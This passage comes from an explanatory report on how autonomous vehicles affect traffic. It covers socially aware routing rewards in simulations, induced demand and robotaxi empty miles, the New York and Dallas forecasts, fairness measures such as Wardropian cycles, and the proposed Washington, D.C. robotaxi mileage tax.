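Raising the weight β to 0.2 in Ingolstadt shortened human drivers' trips by only another 0.1 percentage points and reduced the AVs' saving by 1.3 points. The overall saving fell from 0.88% to about 0.4%, slightly below the saving with selfish AVs. At a β of 0.5, human drivers' travel times improved further, but those of the AVs and the system as a whole worsened. In Provins, the weight could be higher, but overall travel times worsened at a β of 1.

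The theory of tolls would suggest otherwise. In *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks*, Sharon, Boyles and colleagues (2019) studied tolls that are too high or too low by the same factor on every road. β is such a factor. They proved that if every driver pays, total travel time never rises as the factor increases from 0 to 1, and is lowest at 1. As the factor increases above 1, total travel time never falls, and it can become far longer than with no toll. By this result, a β of 0.5 should do at least as well as 0.1.

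Only 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt took marginal cost into account, but that alone does not explain the difference. The human drivers kept their habits, so the theory would treat them as a constant amount of traffic on each road, and the proof still holds for the AVs that choose among those roads. In Yi and Wei's example of altruism that backfires, by contrast, human drivers respond to the AVs by moving to worse routes.

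The AVs' choices are also hard to reconcile with their reward. With a β of 0.2, an AV should accept an extra second of travel only if it saves everyone else at least five. If the AVs had learned this well, total travel time should not have risen.

One possible reason is that the theorem assumes steady traffic and travel times that rise smoothly as roads fill, whereas the simulated vehicles queue at junctions. The AVs may also have settled on a poor equilibrium, as in the example where tolls tripled the total cost. Or the reward may be noisy, because removing one car can change the order in which many others pass through a junction, and the marginal cost adds up these changes over more than a thousand vehicles. If this produces a random error of 60 seconds, the reward is off by 6 seconds at a β of 0.1 but by 30 seconds at 0.5, which could easily hide the difference between two routes.

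The losses at higher β may therefore be due more to imperfect training than to altruism itself. Averaging several reruns of each day would reduce the noise and help to separate the two explanations, but it would take several times as much computation. Until then, planners would have to find the best β for their city by trial.

### Making only the most influential AVs socially aware

Psarou and colleagues also tested whether a few socially aware AVs could produce most of the benefit. They simulated 800,000 combinations of route choices in Ingolstadt and, for each vehicle, calculated the system's average travel time under each of its four routes. They gave a high impact score to vehicles whose routes led to very different averages. They then gave the social reward, with a β of 0.1, only to the AVs with the highest scores and left the rest selfish.

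| AVs with the social reward | Human drivers | Socially aware AVs | Selfish AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66% | – | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| 10%, chosen at random | +1.60% | −3.45% | −3.78% | −0.54% |
| 10% with the most influence | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% | −0.61% |
| 40% with the most influence | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% | −0.76% |
| 50% with the most influence | +1.17% | −3.51% | −4.05% | −0.81% |
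| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | – | −0.88% |

A randomly chosen 10% of the AVs gave human drivers 10% of the full benefit. The most influential 10% gave them about 25%, and the most influential 40% gave them 68%. Choosing AVs by influence therefore seems to help, although the difference between the two 10% groups is smaller than the spread between runs. Most vehicles had similar impact scores, which limits how much selection can help.

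Making only the most influential 10% socially aware creates an incentive problem, because their trips were 0.18% longer than before AVs arrived, while the selfish AVs' trips were 4.21% shorter. The gap is about 53 seconds on a 20-minute trip. Passengers in the socially aware cars would have good reason to ask for the selfish setting, and if they got it, everyone else would lose the benefit.

However, social awareness may not have caused most of this gap. The most influential vehicles may have trips on which an AV can gain little whatever its reward. The table fits this explanation, since the AVs' average gain stayed close to 3.8% whichever of them were socially aware. The averages would match those in the table if the most influential tenth always gained about nothing and the rest gained about 4.2%. When a random 10% were socially aware, the gap was only 0.33 percentage points, or 4 seconds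 on a 20-minute trip, which is within the spread. The fairest test would compare the influential AVs' gains with those of the same vehicles under a selfish reward.

Even a small gap gives each owner a reason to leave considerate driving to others. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls* that tolls have an advantage because authorities can impose them, whereas nobody can assume altruism or make it mandatory. That is true of human drivers, but a city could require a minimum β as a condition of a robotaxi company's licence. An operator that controls the whole fleet could also spread the burden by giving different cars the social reward on different days. Checking that a company's software uses the agreed β would be harder than collecting a toll.

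### Four million extra simulations

Calculating marginal cost takes one extra simulation per AV per day. Training 414 AVs for 10,000 days in the Ingolstadt case therefore took about 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this extra computation a key limitation.

In the Csömör experiment, each simulated day took about 11 seconds. At that speed, 4.14 million simulations would take one computer almost a year and a half. The reruns for a given day do not depend on one another, so 1,000 processors could finish them in about half a day. This is feasible for a city of a thousand vehicles. But with ten times as many vehicles and the same share of AVs, there would be ten times as many reruns, and each would take longer.

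Rewarding only the most influential 40% of the AVs cuts the reruns to about 1.66 million. Finding those AVs takes another 800,000 simulations, which brings the total to about 2.46 million, 40% fewer than rewarding every AV would require. Rewarding only the most influential 10% would reduce the total to about 1.2 million, but most of the benefit to human drivers would be lost.

A learned model could need less computation than either. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer trained a model to predict a whole system's performance and used its predictions to calculate difference rewards quickly in two air traffic control problems. The 800,000 simulated combinations from Ingolstadt could be used to train a similar model of road traffic. Its errors would have to be small, since one car's effect is tiny compared with total travel time.

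Travel-time formulas for roads make the reruns unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) calculates its reward from each road's travel-time curve, adding a vehicle's own time to the delay it causes others. On the standard curve, the delay a vehicle causes others is a fixed multiple of its own delay, so in Ramos and colleagues' method each car can calculate its toll at the end of a trip without data about other vehicles.

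This method could work on real streets, where nobody can rerun a day with one car missing. But it fails when the vehicle that causes a delay is not delayed itself. On the two-route network, the AV that held up another for 21 seconds had the right of way. The formula would assign it almost no penalty, because its own delay would barely reflect the delay it caused.

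## Extra trips, empty driving and blocked streets

The routing simulations assume a fixed number of trips and a traveller in every car. On real streets, AVs also change how much people travel, and they often drive empty. Both effects can increase everyone's travel times, even if each AV brakes, merges and chooses its route well.

### Where the extra driving comes from

People mind time in a car less if they can work or sleep there. Suppose a commuter would pay $20 to avoid an hour of driving but only $10 to avoid an hour as a passenger. The commuter would then pay the same $10 to avoid a 30-minute drive or a 60-minute ride, and so might accept a home twice as far from work. Auto Connected Car's *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) uses the same two commutes to explain how AVs could make cities sprawl. Low fares would also add trips, including short ones that people now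 walk or skip.

Some AV passengers would otherwise take a bus or train. If a transit agency loses enough riders, it may cut services, and then more people need cars. Ride-hailing is a precedent. *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* cites a 2018 study that attributed almost half of the growth in San Francisco's driving to ride-hailing. Researchers at MIT had predicted in 2014 that ride-hailing could cut traffic, and two of them later backed away from that conclusion.

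Empty driving is the third source. A private AV could drop its owner at work 10 miles away, go home to avoid a parking charge and return in the evening, covering 40 miles a day instead of 20. A robotaxi drives empty to its next passenger, to and from its depot, and sometimes while it waits for a booking.

### When added traffic cancels a capacity gain

On the standard road curve, the time each vehicle loses to congestion depends only on traffic divided by capacity. If AVs raise capacity by 10% and traffic also grows by 10%, every trip takes as long as it did before AVs, and any further traffic makes trips take longer.

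The table shows the illustrative lane from the earlier headway example with 6% more traffic, roughly the average forecast in the research below. In this example, delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity.

| Vehicles in the lane | Change in capacity | Change in delay per vehicle with 6% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| AVs that keep human headways | 0% | +26% |
| 50% AVs, no radio link | −14% | +133% |
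| 50% AVs, radio link, random order | +3% | +11% |
| 50% AVs, radio link, clustered | +15% | −29% |
| 100% AVs, radio link | +88% | −90% |

A modest rise in driving would outweigh the capacity gain from a half-automated fleet, with automated and human-driven vehicles in random order, but not the gain from a fully automated fleet of linked vehicles. Short headways help most on highways, but the extra trips also use city streets, where junctions limit capacity. *The Applications of GIS-based Megaregion Transportation Planning Model* (2024) modelled the region between Dallas, Houston and San Antonio and found that AVs made destinations easier to reach but increased congestion in urban areas.

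The delay from extra trips depends on their timing as much as their number. If a bottleneck lets 1,900 vehicles an hour through and exactly that many arrive, 6% more traffic leaves 114 vehicles queuing after an hour, and the last of them waits 3.6 minutes. The same extra trips would cause no delay at midnight, when the bottleneck has spare capacity.

Faster roads can also attract more traffic. Auld, Zuniga-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions between Climate Policy and Technology-Influenced Travel Behavior*, study how to limit the driving that cooperative cruise control would induce. If enough new drivers appear to restore the old congestion, the added capacity lets more people travel but does not shorten travel times.

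### What the forecasts add up to

In a 2026 meta-analysis in *Travel Behaviour and Society*, Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates of AVs' effect on total driving from 26 articles. The average forecast was a 5.95% increase in vehicle miles (Nordqvist 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). Naz puts the increase at about 5.3% for shared AVs and 6.9% for private ones (Lopez 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*).

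Mattingly, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026), thinks even increases of this size would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming important junctions. The bottleneck calculation supports this for a road that is already full, but a road with a tenth of its capacity to spare would absorb the increase with little delay.

Individual forecasts vary widely around the average. An earlier review from the Technical University of Vienna, which Mobility Lab summarizes, put the increase from widespread private AVs at 15% to 59%. The consultancy Fehr & Peers has tested AVs in regional planning models. Its *How Will Autonomous Vehicles Influence the Future of Travel?* recommends a range of forecasts rather than a single figure because outcomes 20 or more years ahead are uncertain.

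In these forecasts, "shared" can mean that people use the same car one after another, which saves parking spaces but not miles, or that they ride together. Naz and Mattingly argue that only riding together would reduce congestion, according to Auto Connected Car. This could explain why their two averages are so close.

The main objection to this evidence is that almost all of it comes from models. Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, classified the studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most relied on simulations, synthetic demand or travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. Many assume that AVs make travel time less burdensome, which almost guarantees that they predict more driving. Riggs prefers operating data, and notes that the share of Waymo's miles driven empty fell from about 63% to 44% after 2023.

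Riggs is right that the 5.95% is not a measurement. The 195 estimates are also not all independent, because articles contributed more than seven each on average. But operating data are incomplete too, because they show where a robotaxi drove but not whether its passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

### Empty miles in California

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage every quarter. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses these reports from August 2023 to December 2025. They cover 13.8 million Waymo trips and 86.3 million miles, divided into miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger aboard.

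Waymo's cars carried a passenger for 53.6% of the total distance. The share was 36% in the first month and has stayed at 55% to 57% since mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. Most of the steady improvement came from shorter drives to the pickup, probably because a larger fleet usually has a car nearby. The miles driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

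These percentages measure distance, but several news reports describe them as a share of time. The headline of Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, is about the time robotaxis spend without passengers, and Dallas Observer's *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain* refers to vehicle hours. The study's only figure for time is the wait between trips, which was about 18 minutes by the end of 2025 and averaged 28.6 minutes over the whole period. A car may be parked for much of that wait.

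Robotaxis drive about the same share of their distance empty as human ride-hailing drivers, for whom earlier research put the share at over 40%. Abdelhalim told Smith that one reason central control has not done better is that a company has to send its cars out from depots, whereas human drivers start from homes all over the city.

The traffic a robotaxi trip adds depends on what the trip replaces. The next table assumes that 44% of robotaxi miles and 40% of ride-hailing miles are driven without passengers, that private cars drive no extra distance to park, and that buses keep running when their riders switch to robotaxis.

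| What the passenger would have done | Vehicle miles before | Vehicle miles by robotaxi | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 1.67 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| Driven a private car | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Each figure is per mile with the passenger aboard. A robotaxi would have to carry an average of 1.8 separate parties at a time to drive no more miles than the private cars it replaced, even if it made no detours. Waymo's trips averaged 1.4 people, counting each member of a party separately.

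No published study seems to compare street speeds before and after a robotaxi launch, and such a comparison would be hard to make. If robotaxis account for 1% of traffic in a city centre and half of their miles are additional, delay rises by 2% on the fourth-power curve. A driver who used to lose 10 minutes to congestion would then lose another 12 seconds, which ordinary week-to-week variation would hide. Across California the effect must be far smaller, since Waymo accounts for about 0.04% of the state's traffic.

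### Parking instead of circling

A robotaxi that parks between trips adds no moving traffic while it waits. Waymo calls this staging and wants cities to set up permits for it. In Streetsblog USA's *We Have More in Common With Urbanists Than You Might Think* (2026), the company bases its case on a study it requested, in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine modeled the practice and found that waiting at the curb cut empty miles by more than 60%. Streetsblog SF's *Op-Ed* (2026), a reply that opposes free curb space for the company, says that Waymo also funded the study and may already park its cars between rides if it follows the usual rules and pays the usual fees.

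Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* (2024), an independent simulation of ride-hailing in Austin, found a smaller benefit. Drivers who parked instead of cruising drove 25% fewer empty miles in dense areas, but passengers waited 18% longer because cruising cars are more likely to be near the next customer.

Unlike a ride-hailing platform, Waymo owns its cars and pays for every empty mile, so it has a reason to avoid wasteful driving. But it is not charged for the delay its cars cause. In the earlier example, an empty car joining a road with 100 vehicles adds about 10 minutes to other people's combined travel time. A selfish operator would ignore that delay if cruising brought in customers sooner, whereas a socially aware one would weigh it against the shorter wait.

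### Robotaxis that stop in the street

A stopped car can do more harm than a circling one. Suppose a street lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and could carry 1,200, and a robotaxi blocks it for 10 minutes with no way round. The queue reaches 100 vehicles and takes another 10 minutes to clear, for a total delay of about 1,000 minutes across all vehicles. A 20-minute blockage causes four times as much delay, because twice as many vehicles wait twice as long. Nobody is at the wheel to move the car, so the total delay depends heavily on how fast the company can restart or remove it.

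San Francisco had this problem early with Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In The Autopian's *Robotaxis Create No Net Positive*, Jeff Tumlin, who ran the city's transport system, recalls warning Cruise's chief executive that the city could not have dozens of immobilized cars blocking its train lines. According to the article, Cruise's cars went on to do what Tumlin predicted and blocked emergency vehicles. A blocked rail line is especially disruptive because a train cannot steer around a car and may carry hundreds of people.

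The problem continued after Cruise. People Newspapers' *Autonomous Vehicles Could Reduce DFW Traffic, SMU Study Finds* (2026) mentions high-profile blockages in Dallas, and the Dallas Observer refers to reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency vehicles. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator called on all AV makers to address vehicles interfering with emergency scenes, according to Basenor's *Robotaxi Traffic Warning*.

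How often this happens per mile is unclear, partly because the usual safety statistics count crashes. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticises one favourable safety report for leaving out blocked emergency vehicles and cars parked in bike lanes.

Ordinary breakdowns mostly happen one at a time, but cars that run the same software can all fail to handle the same flood, power cut or loss of phone signal. In May 2026, Waymo temporarily suspended operations after one of its cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. Suspending service is sensible if the cars can first get out of the way, but a fleet that stops where it is could block many junctions at once.

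### Why New York expects more traffic and Dallas less

Two reports from mid-2026 reach opposite conclusions about how AVs will affect congestion. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, by Open Plans and a transport research programme at Hunter College, predicts that robotaxis will worsen congestion in New York. A study led by Khaled Abdelghany at Southern Methodist University (SMU) predicts that AVs will reduce it in Dallas–Fort Worth.

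Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, while Uber, Lyft and similar cars in New York drive 1.49. Replacing the New York cars with robotaxis that match Waymo's California ratio would raise total mileage by 14.8%. Empty miles would rise by 45%, from 0.49 to 0.71 for every mile with a passenger.

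Scarce parking could widen the gap. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked, and according to the report, each percentage point less adds 1.5% to empty miles. If they parked for only 33% of their waiting time, empty miles would be 37% higher and the cars would drive about 1.97 miles per passenger mile, a third more than New York's current for-hire cars. But because demand in New York is dense, the next passenger might be closer than in California, which would reduce empty driving.

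The forecast depends even more on which trips the robotaxis replace. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Kuntzman, 2026) estimates that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if they replaced no other taxi trips. If they drove the same 293,800 miles but took over existing for-hire trips, the 14.8% gap implies an increase of only about 38,000 miles a day. Waymo replied that its empty share is falling and that it could not replace the whole for-hire fleet, since it had about 3,500 cars nationwide and New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers.

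In the Dallas study, described in SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion*, Abdelghany and colleagues use the regional planners' travel model to simulate 2045 with AVs at 25%, 50% or 100% of traffic. At 100%, delay falls by 33% without new lanes. The AVs communicate with one another and drive at steadier speeds. KERA News' *Driverless cars are driving change beyond the roadways* (2026) adds that there would be fewer crashes. Links between cars and traffic signals contributed little to the reduction in delay.

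The university's summary does not mention empty trips, pooled rides or fares. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, about 10% more traffic would cancel a 33% cut in delay, and 6% more would shrink the cut to about 15%. An earlier model of the same region suggests that empty trips matter. Mondal, Ruiz Juri and Bhat added them to a scenario in which 40% of vehicles were AVs and ride-hailing carried 4% of trips. The empty trips alone accounted for 22 million vehicle miles and significantly affected congestion.

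The SMU team did test one way AVs could change travel. With full adoption, total hours on the road fell by at least 19% when both households and jobs moved from the core counties to outlying areas or other cities. Moving jobs as well as homes takes traffic away from the most crowded roads. If only homes moved, as in the 60-minute commute above, people would drive farther and the result could easily be worse.

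The New York forecast is in miles and the Dallas forecast is in hours, so both could be right, because linked AVs might drive more miles in less time. Neither headline figure shows how many more trips people would take if fares fell. The New York forecast holds the number of trips fixed in its replacement case and adds robotaxi trips to existing ones in its other case.

The organisations behind the forecasts have interests too. Open Plans campaigns for less driving and questions in *Robotaxis in NYC* whether robotaxis belong in the city at all. It also shares a parent company with Streetsblog, which published Kuntzman's article. NCTCOG, the regional planning council that partly funded the Dallas study and supplied its model, says in *Connected and Automated Vehicles* that it wants to advance the deployment of AVs. Waymo, which disputes the New York report, would profit from entering the New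 York market and from easier access to the curb.

The New York forecast is the better guide to the direction of change over the next several years, though the effects are small. Robotaxis already drive empty. The Dallas benefit was greatest with an all-AV fleet, which no region is close to having. In the earlier headway example, a 2% share of AVs would lower a lane's capacity by about half a percent, even with radio links.

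## Who gains and who pays

AVs can shorten the average trip while making some people's trips longer. Suppose ten commuters each take 20 minutes to get to work, and four then switch to AVs.

| Commuters | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Three AV passengers | 20 | 15 |
| One AV passenger on a slower route | 20 | 24 |
| Four human drivers | 20 | 20 |
| Two human drivers | 20 | 23 |
| Average of all ten | 20 | 19.5 |

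The average falls by half a minute, but three of the ten commuters lose time.

### Measures of fairness

Researchers can compare AV passengers with human drivers by subtracting one group's average change in travel time from the other's. Here AV passengers save 2.75 minutes on average and human drivers lose 1 minute, a difference of 3.75 minutes.

That figure does not show the differences among the four AV passengers, three of whom save 5 minutes while the other loses 4. The change for the worst-off traveller, a loss of 4 minutes, measures the largest burden on any one person but not how many people bear it.

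For neighbourhoods and income groups, a common measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use mainly for incomes:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The sum adds up the differences in travel time between all pairs of travellers, counting each pair twice. Here n is the number of travellers and x̄ is their average travel time. G is 0 if all trips take equally long and rises towards 1 as travel times become more unequal. In the example, G rises from 0 to 0.09.

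The coefficient does not depend on where the commuters live, so average travel times for each neighbourhood should be reported with it. If the three fastest AV passengers and two of the unaffected drivers live in one neighbourhood and the other five commuters live in another, the average falls to 17 minutes in the first and rises to 22 in the second. The coefficient also does not measure how long trips are overall, and would stay at 0.09 if every trip took twice as long.

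### Car users and bus riders in Madison

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Impacts of Public Transit and Automobiles*, simulated University Avenue in Madison, Wisconsin, and surrounding roads. They used car travel to represent high-income people and bus travel to represent low-income people. They assumed that public funding would pay for automated buses, so buses in the simulation became automated before most cars. In the table, linked AVs exchange data by radio, and times are in minutes.

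| Cars | Buses | Bus trip | Car trip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human-driven | Human-driven | 11.8 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| 30% AVs, 70% human-driven | AVs | 11.3 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 70% AVs, 30% linked AVs | Linked AVs | 10.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 15% AVs, 85% linked AVs | Linked AVs | 10.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| All linked AVs | Linked AVs | 10.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Everyone gains, but car travel times fall by 50% and bus travel times by only 13%. Six minutes of every bus trip is a fixed allowance for getting to the stop, which automation does not reduce. Buses also have to stay on the crowded main road, while cars can use side roads. With 30% AVs, even people who still drive themselves gain more than people on the automated buses.

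The car figures probably overstate the gain. Average car speed rose from 19.2 to 29.2 km/h, which would shorten a trip of fixed length by 34%, not 50%. Multiplying time by speed gives about 3.1 km per car at the start and 2.4 km at the end, so the average car seems to have driven a shorter distance in the automated scenarios. For a trip of fixed length, time spent on the bus would fall by 21%. Car users still gain more, but the difference is smaller than in the table.

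The simulated AVs also followed more closely than those on the road today. They kept a time gap of 0.9 seconds, or 0.6 with a radio link, whereas the recorded AVs described earlier had a target gap of about 2 seconds behind a human driver. Because Cai and colleagues divided daily traffic counts by 24, they simulated an average hour rather than rush hour. The study had no data on individual incomes, so it counted even well-paid bus riders as poor.

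Cai and colleagues also review studies with more encouraging results. In Dallas–Fort Worth, shared AVs improved access most in neighbourhoods with more vulnerable residents, although people over 65 gained less. In a model of the Washington, D.C., region, AVs carrying several passengers, or better public transport, narrowed the gap between groups or slowed its growth. Who gains therefore depends largely on whether AVs are private cars or a service that people without cars can afford.

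### Residential streets in Baltimore

*Investigating the Effect of Connected Vehicles (CV) Route Guidance* (Jeihani, Ansariyar and colleagues, 2022) models a small part of Baltimore during a 15-minute incident on a main road, the Alameda. Simulated people drive the cars, but software chooses the routes of connected cars, which have a data link. Every 30 seconds, it gives each connected car a new route chosen to suit that car's driver.

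The average trip took 110 seconds on a normal day and 164 seconds with the incident and no connected cars. As the share of connected cars rose, the average fell steadily to 132 seconds at 85% and stayed there up to 100%. In heavier traffic, the average stopped falling at a lower share, about 50% when demand was almost one and a half times as high.

The connected cars saved time partly by leaving the Alameda for smaller streets. Windemere and Lakeside Avenues are residential roads with one lane in each direction, a 25 mph limit and stop signs. When there were many connected cars, trips slowed along both avenues and southbound on Tivoly Avenue, another single-lane street.

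Jeihani and colleagues measure equity by average travel time and conclude that connected cars improve equity. But in their results, some streets got slower while the average fell, which is a good reason not to accept this conclusion. The study has no income data, so it cannot show whether the people who lost time were rich or poor.

It also tested reserving a lane of the Alameda for connected buses, which shortened their trips by 11.9% when the reservation lasted 15 minutes and by 16.4% when it lasted 30. Compared with the shorter reservation, the longer one made trips 6% slower for connected cars but 15% slower for unconnected cars.

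### Why passengers would choose a selfish car

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, give an example with three drivers who each take 5 minutes without coordination. With coordination, two take 3 minutes and the third takes 6, so the average falls to 4. Suppose all three trips take 5 minutes again if the third driver joins the others on the quick route. The third driver then saves 1 minute, while the other two lose 4 minutes between them.

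Passengers in altruistic AVs are in the same position as the third driver. In the two-road example, their trips take 50% longer than those of human drivers when AVs make up half the traffic. Anyone who could choose the car's setting would have reason to choose the selfish one, and a robotaxi company whose cars took slower routes to reduce other people's delays would lose customers to one whose cars did not.

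This is less of a problem when social awareness adds little or no time to the passenger's trip, as with traffic smoothing or the small weight on others' delay that worked best in Ingolstadt. When it adds more, a fleet operator can share out the slower trips, a regulator can require all companies to follow the same rule, or those who save time can pay those who lose it.

### Limiting the detour

An operator can limit how much slower anyone's assigned route is than the one they would have chosen. Hoffmann and colleagues describe earlier work on minimizing total travel time under this limit.

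The limit need not reduce the saving much. In the two-road example with half the traffic altruistic AVs, the AVs all take the wide road. Their trips take 22.5 minutes instead of the original 20, and the average across all traffic is 18.75 minutes. Suppose the operator allows at most 1.25 minutes of extra travel, half the increase AVs face without the limit. One in six AVs then stays on the narrow road, trips on the wide road take 21.25 minutes, and the overall average is 19.06 minutes. Each AV passenger loses at most half as much time as without the limit, and the system keeps three quarters of the saving.

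### Taking turns

Hoffmann and colleagues propose that travellers take turns on the slower routes. In their three-driver example, each driver takes the quick route for two days and the slow one for a day. Total travel time is as low as possible every day, and after three days each driver has averaged 4 minutes. They call such a schedule a Wardropian cycle, after Wardrop, who defined the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

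A cycle provably always exists for people making the same trip. Each driver on a list is given a route, so that every route has the right number of drivers. The routes then move down the list by one place each day, with the last returning to the top. After as many days as there are drivers, everyone has used each route the same number of times as everyone else.

With 100 drivers that would take 100 days, but the cycle is shorter if the numbers of vehicles on the routes have a common divisor greater than 1. In the bypass example from the start, the optimum puts 75 vehicles on the main road and 25 on the bypass. Both numbers are divisible by 25, so the list can move 25 places a day and the cycle takes four days. Each driver spends three days at 17.5 minutes and one at 25, an average of 19.4 minutes instead of 20.

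If the optimum were a split of 74 and 26, the cycle would last 50 days. Using 75 and 25 instead would add almost nothing to total travel time, because small changes in the split have little effect near the optimum. A planner could therefore often get a much shorter cycle by accepting a slightly longer total travel time.

Partway through a cycle, some drivers are ahead of others. To measure this, Hoffmann and colleagues add up how far each driver's trips have been above or below the average, square each total and average the squares. In the four-day cycle, the result is 10.5 on the first day, 14.1 on the second, 10.5 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

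A simpler rule suggested for real cities gives the fastest routes each day to whoever has lost the most time so far. It works even if the travellers or routes change from day to day, although it may never make everyone exactly equal.

In a simulation of Barcelona, the exact cycles cut total travel time by 670 vehicle-hours compared with the user equilibrium. Half of the cycles lasted 11 days or less, but 5% lasted more than 90. With the simpler rule, less than 7% of the first day's inequity remained after ten days in Barcelona, Anaheim and Sioux Falls. Because the measure squares the differences, the typical gap between a driver and the average could still be about a quarter of its first-day size when 7% of the inequity remains.

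These savings depend on everyone following the schedule. A driver can still save time on a slow day by ignoring it, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the system could monitor users and expel those who cheat. They expect few to do so because everyone gains over the whole cycle, but they have not tested whether travellers would accept the schedule.

Slow days may also fall at bad times, such as the morning of a job interview. Another proposal, Karma, lets people bid credits for the fast route so that those in a hurry can go first. Hoffmann and colleagues object that Karma reaches the lowest total travel time only if its auction rules are well designed.

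Turn-taking helps AV passengers less in mixed traffic, because human drivers do not take turns. When altruistic AVs make up half the traffic in the two-road example, they all use the slower road every day, so they have no faster route to take turns on. Adding the detour limit gives them some fast trips, but each passenger still averages 20.6 minutes, slightly more than before. Without the limit, turn-taking leaves every AV passenger better off than before only when AVs make up more than 75% of traffic.

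### Tolls and refunds

A toll can even out drivers' costs within a single day, but whether they gain from it depends on how the revenue is used. In the three-driver example, a toll worth 3 minutes on the quick route makes either route cost the equivalent of 6 minutes. All three drivers are then worse off than at the original 5 minutes, even though total travel time has fallen. If the authority divides the revenue equally among them, each gets back the equivalent of 2 minutes and the net cost falls to 4.

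The effect of a toll also depends on income. A dollar is worth 3 minutes to a driver who would pay $20 to save an hour, but 6 minutes to one who would pay only $10, so the second driver takes the slow road. A toll without a refund thus tends to put poorer people on slower routes. With the refund, the poorer driver gains most in this example, because each driver's 67-cent share is worth 4 minutes to the poorer driver and reduces that driver's net cost to 2 minutes.

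### Charging AVs alone or every car

People who keep driving themselves did not choose to share the road with AVs. When selfish AVs take the faster streets, as in the Ingolstadt simulation, human drivers lose time because of a technology that benefits other people. On this view, travel times before AVs are the right baseline, and AV companies have a duty to at least not make human drivers' trips slower than that.

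The objection is that every new road user delays others. A person who buys a first car and joins the morning rush slows everyone as much as an AV that drives the same way, and nobody asks that person to compensate existing drivers. If AVs had to pay for the delay they cause, consistency would also require paying them when they smooth traffic for the cars behind.

For ordinary delay, the case for equal treatment seems stronger, partly because tolling only AVs may not work. A selfish AV that pays a toll equal to its marginal cost chooses the same routes as an altruistic one, so in the two-road example the toll would not shorten anyone's trip unless AVs made up more than a third of traffic.

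In *Testimony on Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*, the think tank Institute for Progress argues that any mileage tax on robotaxis should also cover human-driven ride-hailing, because taxing AVs alone would discourage a safer technology. It favours a general congestion charge later. It also cites an estimate that the District's petrol tax comes to about 1.4 cents a mile, less than a tenth of the 15 cents then proposed for AVs.

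Robotaxi fleets may still be a sensible place to start. Awad Abdelhalim, who analysed Waymo's empty miles, supports a mileage fee for commercial AVs in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*. Robotaxi operators already track and report mileage, and they pay no petrol tax on electric vehicles. Abdelhalim estimates that Waymo would have paid over $2.7 million in fuel taxes, or about 4 cents a mile, if it had used petrol SUVs for its 66.7 million Californian miles in 2025. Replacing fuel tax would therefore justify only part of a 15-cent charge. The rest would have to reflect costs such as congestion, which human-driven taxis also cause.

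### The Washington, D.C., bill

Washington, D.C., considered such a charge in 2026. The *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, introduced in the D.C. Council in May, would have taxed commercial AVs at 15 cents a mile, with or without a passenger. It would have limited each company to 200 cars until 2028. To expand after that, a company would have needed an approved plan to minimize empty driving and serve all eight wards.

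*Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that AV companies objected to the tax at a hearing in July, while business and community groups proposed a fee per trip. That fee would be the same however far the car drove empty to reach its passenger. At Waymo's California average of 2.8 empty miles per trip, the 15-cent-per-mile tax would add 42 cents per trip for the empty miles alone, which gives the company a reason to reduce them.

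Neither version of the mileage tax would match the delay a car causes. On the congested main road in the bypass example, one vehicle adds about 10 minutes to other people's travel time, worth about $3.30 at $20 an hour. The tax on a five-mile trip there would be 75 cents. It would be the same on an empty road at night, where the delay is close to zero. Cort, in *Support for the B26-0684*, backed the tax but cited a 2020 study of the District that found AVs would significantly increase congestion without strong measures such as congestion pricing.

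The duty to plan for less empty driving was weaker than the tax. The Sierra Club's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit, Traffic Congestion* (2026) points out that the bill did not define "minimize", so nobody could check whether a company had complied. A limit on empty miles per trip would be easy to measure and less risky than a limit on the empty share of mileage, which a company could meet by taking passengers on longer routes.

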